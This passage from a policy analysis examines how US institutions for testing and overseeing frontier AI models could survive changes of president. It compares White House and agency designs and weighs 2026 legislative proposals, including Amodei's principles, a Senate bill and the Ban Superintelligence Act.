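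| National Security Council process | Some stay for a time; the new president chooses the rest | Its own copies go to the National Archives | Only those that an agency signed | None |
| Temporary task force | Members leave office or return to their regular work | Scattered among the members' agencies | The safety accord, if companies keep to it | None |
| Office founded in law | Career staff stay unless dismissed; the director usually resigns | The office keeps them, if the law treats them as agency records | The office's own agreements continue | Those in the law remain |

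The difference in records comes from the Presidential Records Act of 1978. When a president leaves, the papers of White House units that only advise him go to the National Archives. His successor can ask for them if current business requires it, but new staff first have to know that a particular paper exists. Under any of the four designs, the agencies that ran the tests would keep the original test reports. The new administration would lack the record of why the Treasury objected, what the company promised in return for a release date, and who was supposed to check.

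Agreements with AI companies are also more likely to outlast a president if an agency holds them. The Commerce Department's testing arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the change from Biden to Trump, while Biden's reporting requirement for companies, which rested on an executive order, did not. A requirement set by statute would still bind companies under a new president in 2029, though a president who opposed it could neglect to enforce it.

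The office created by statute looks best on this test, but it could still end up without staff, as the White House pandemic office did. A Senate-confirmed director would probably resign when the old president left. Federal vacancies law would normally let an acting director serve for up to 300 days after an inauguration, and longer once the president had sent the Senate a nominee. At OpenAI's recent pace, a developer could release four flagship models in that time. The office would need career staff who could keep running tests and receiving reports under an acting director with little political support.

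The National Security Council staff are the most likely to be working in some form on a new president's first day, because every president needs them. But they might not be working on AI. Presidents choose the subjects of the council's committees, and space policy often had to wait while the staff dealt with foreign crises.

### Putting the work in an agency

The parts of each design that an agency holds are the most likely to survive. Congress could therefore give the technical work and the legal duties to an agency and leave the White House a much smaller job. Commerce's AI centre would be the obvious choice, with the National Security Agency running the classified tests. A law would require developers to submit their most capable models to the centre and report serious incidents to it. About five White House staff would settle disputes between departments, and the president could choose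 where in the White House to place them.

Space policy has partly worked this way. The Transportation Department kept licensing launches throughout the 24 years the Space Council was dormant, because a law required companies to have a licence and the department had staff to issue them. Commerce's satellite-tracking service also outlived the council that planned it, though Congress had to rescue its budget.

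The drawbacks of this option begin with its need for money and skilled people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require developers to submit models to Commerce's centre for testing before release. But the centre could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind companies only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to finish testing on time.

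The institute counts about five frontier developers. If each released a flagship model every 75 days, as OpenAI recently did, the centre would have about 24 models to test each year. It would be testing two at a time if each took 30 days, and six if each took 90. Cheaper versions and models that companies use only internally would add to the workload. AI companies can pay far more than the government does for the skills the testers would need.

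The framework relies on an industry of private assessors that would have to be built from scratch. The institute suggests that, with so few developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. That is probably right for the next few years, when one competent team could get to know every major developer. But if a White House hostile to testing cut that team, as the White House tried to cut satellite tracking, there would be few people elsewhere to take over.

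Commerce also has a conflict of interest, because it promotes American exports and would have to decide whether to delay an important American product. A small White House body could correct a decision that favored the companies too much, but it would have to rely on the testers' judgment on technical questions. It might also be too weak to stop a department from acting alone, as Commerce may have done in June 2026. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring Commerce to consult the other departments before restricting a model, except in an emergency.

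### Proposals that need a permanent administrator

Several current proposals would create work that a temporary task force could not do. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that Trump's order should go further and require testing for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 30 November he published an outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but says companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely.

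*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the proposed rules. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's release, internal training or internal use through "a well-defined administrative process".

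The other two principles concern speed. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. One method would be a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors. He also wants the law to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

A permanent agency with technical staff would be much better suited to running these measures for years than a White House council whose members meet a few times a year. Officials would have to license the testers, read the incident reports and decide whether a new model was capable enough to start the waiting period. Moderating the pace of the whole industry would be the hardest task, because it would require a trusted measure of capability and regular data from every company.

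Amodei's November outline would also give the government more power than Anthropic's October draft bill. According to TechSpot, the bill would let the government block a model's release. The outline extends that power to training and internal use, which is significant because a company could otherwise use a dangerous model on its own networks for months without releasing it.

Leading senators have discussed a similar power. In September John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent such risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal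 court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who should run the tests. That choice would largely determine what kind of administrator the country got.

The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, goes furthest by creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that companies would need the department's permission to work on advanced AI and would have to give it access to their data centres and computer systems. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison. The department's secretary would define "advanced" and could change the definition as the technology improved.

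Outside groups have pressed for less drastic rules that would still bind companies. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute were among the groups that signed a letter to Senate leaders, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in September (ARI, 2026). They asked for independent audits and mandatory standards set by the government. They also wanted states to keep the right to go further, which conflicts with the Senate negotiators' plan.

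Any of these bills would struggle to become law before 2029. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has called AI a top priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation Congress passed, so supporters would need enough votes to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans might cooperate after seeing "the consequences of their inaction". Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan has met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

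Congress has got round this problem before. It created both the national AI research office and the cyber director's office in one defence bill, which became law over Trump's veto in January 2021. Trump had objected to other parts of the bill, so the override is not evidence that Congress would do the same over AI. But it does show that a new office has a better chance inside a bill that members of both parties feel they have to pass.

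### Would such rules favour large companies?

Amodei leads one of the companies that these rules would cover, so David Sacks and Emil Michael's objection that regulation could reduce competition applies directly to his proposals.

The economic argument is sound but incomplete. Evaluators, security staff and lawyers cost roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so these costs weigh more heavily on a small company. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their own evaluators. Anthropic can afford that more easily than a new rival can, and the payments might make the evaluators reluctant to report bad news.

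The Senate negotiators' bill would cover only the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. A small developer would be exempt until it came close to the frontier. It would then face the full cost of complying just as it was becoming a serious competitor, so the exemption only delays the problem. If the government ran the tests and did not charge for them, challengers would have less reason to fear reaching the threshold.

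A waiting period could have the opposite effect. If it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, the leading company would have to wait while its rivals caught up. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, which Amodei said could become longer over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). For the law, Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, technology newsletter, 2026). The gap suggests that Anthropic does not want to accept the longer delay unless its competitors do too.

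Other critics think the company is asking too little of itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that the driver needs to stop, but Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Both criticisms could be right, because a rule can be cheap for the largest companies, expensive for a newcomer and still too weak to prevent a disaster. Congress should therefore judge a testing law by how much it costs a company near the threshold and by what the testers could stop.

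### Objections to permanence

The record of the space councils, including Reagan's veto, supports the objection that presidents resist or ignore bodies they did not choose. Congress can't make a president take advice, so a permanent AI law should not depend on the president taking it. Such a law could require companies to send test results and incident reports to career officials, even if no one in the White House was working on AI. The president would still be free to choose his own coordinator.

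This is only a partial answer, because a president can also deprive an agency of money or appoint a head who opposes its work. Congress could reject such cuts, as it did for satellite tracking, and call the agency's head to testify. The agency would be weaker during such a presidency, but later administrations would inherit its records, legal powers and at least some of its experts.

Delay matters more in AI than in space because a developer can lose its lead in a few weeks. But the four departments in the March 2027 example would spend time arguing with or without a coordinator. A coordinator adds delay mainly when officials can prolong a dispute without consequences. A law could limit this by setting a deadline for each department's written position and stating what happens if the departments miss the final deadline.

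If a missed deadline lets the company release its model, a department that wants the release only has to stall. But making the company keep waiting would let a single department hold up the release without giving a reason. A sensible compromise would be one short extension, after which the company could proceed unless a senior official signed a reasoned objection that a court could review.

Laws that outlast a president can also preserve bad policy. The 1988 law still requires the vice president to chair the Space Council, even though a commission recommended a different chair in 2008. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, warned Curi that AI rules could become outdated much faster. The Ban Superintelligence Act would address this by letting the secretary change the threshold, but that would also give one official great power over which companies could operate.

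Congress could instead write the lasting duties, such as submitting models and reporting incidents, into the law and let the agency set, publish and revise the tests. The power to block a model is the easiest to abuse, so it could expire after perhaps four years unless Congress renewed it. But Congress may let a useful law lapse through neglect or an unrelated dispute. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats faced that risk of lapsing in early December 2026.
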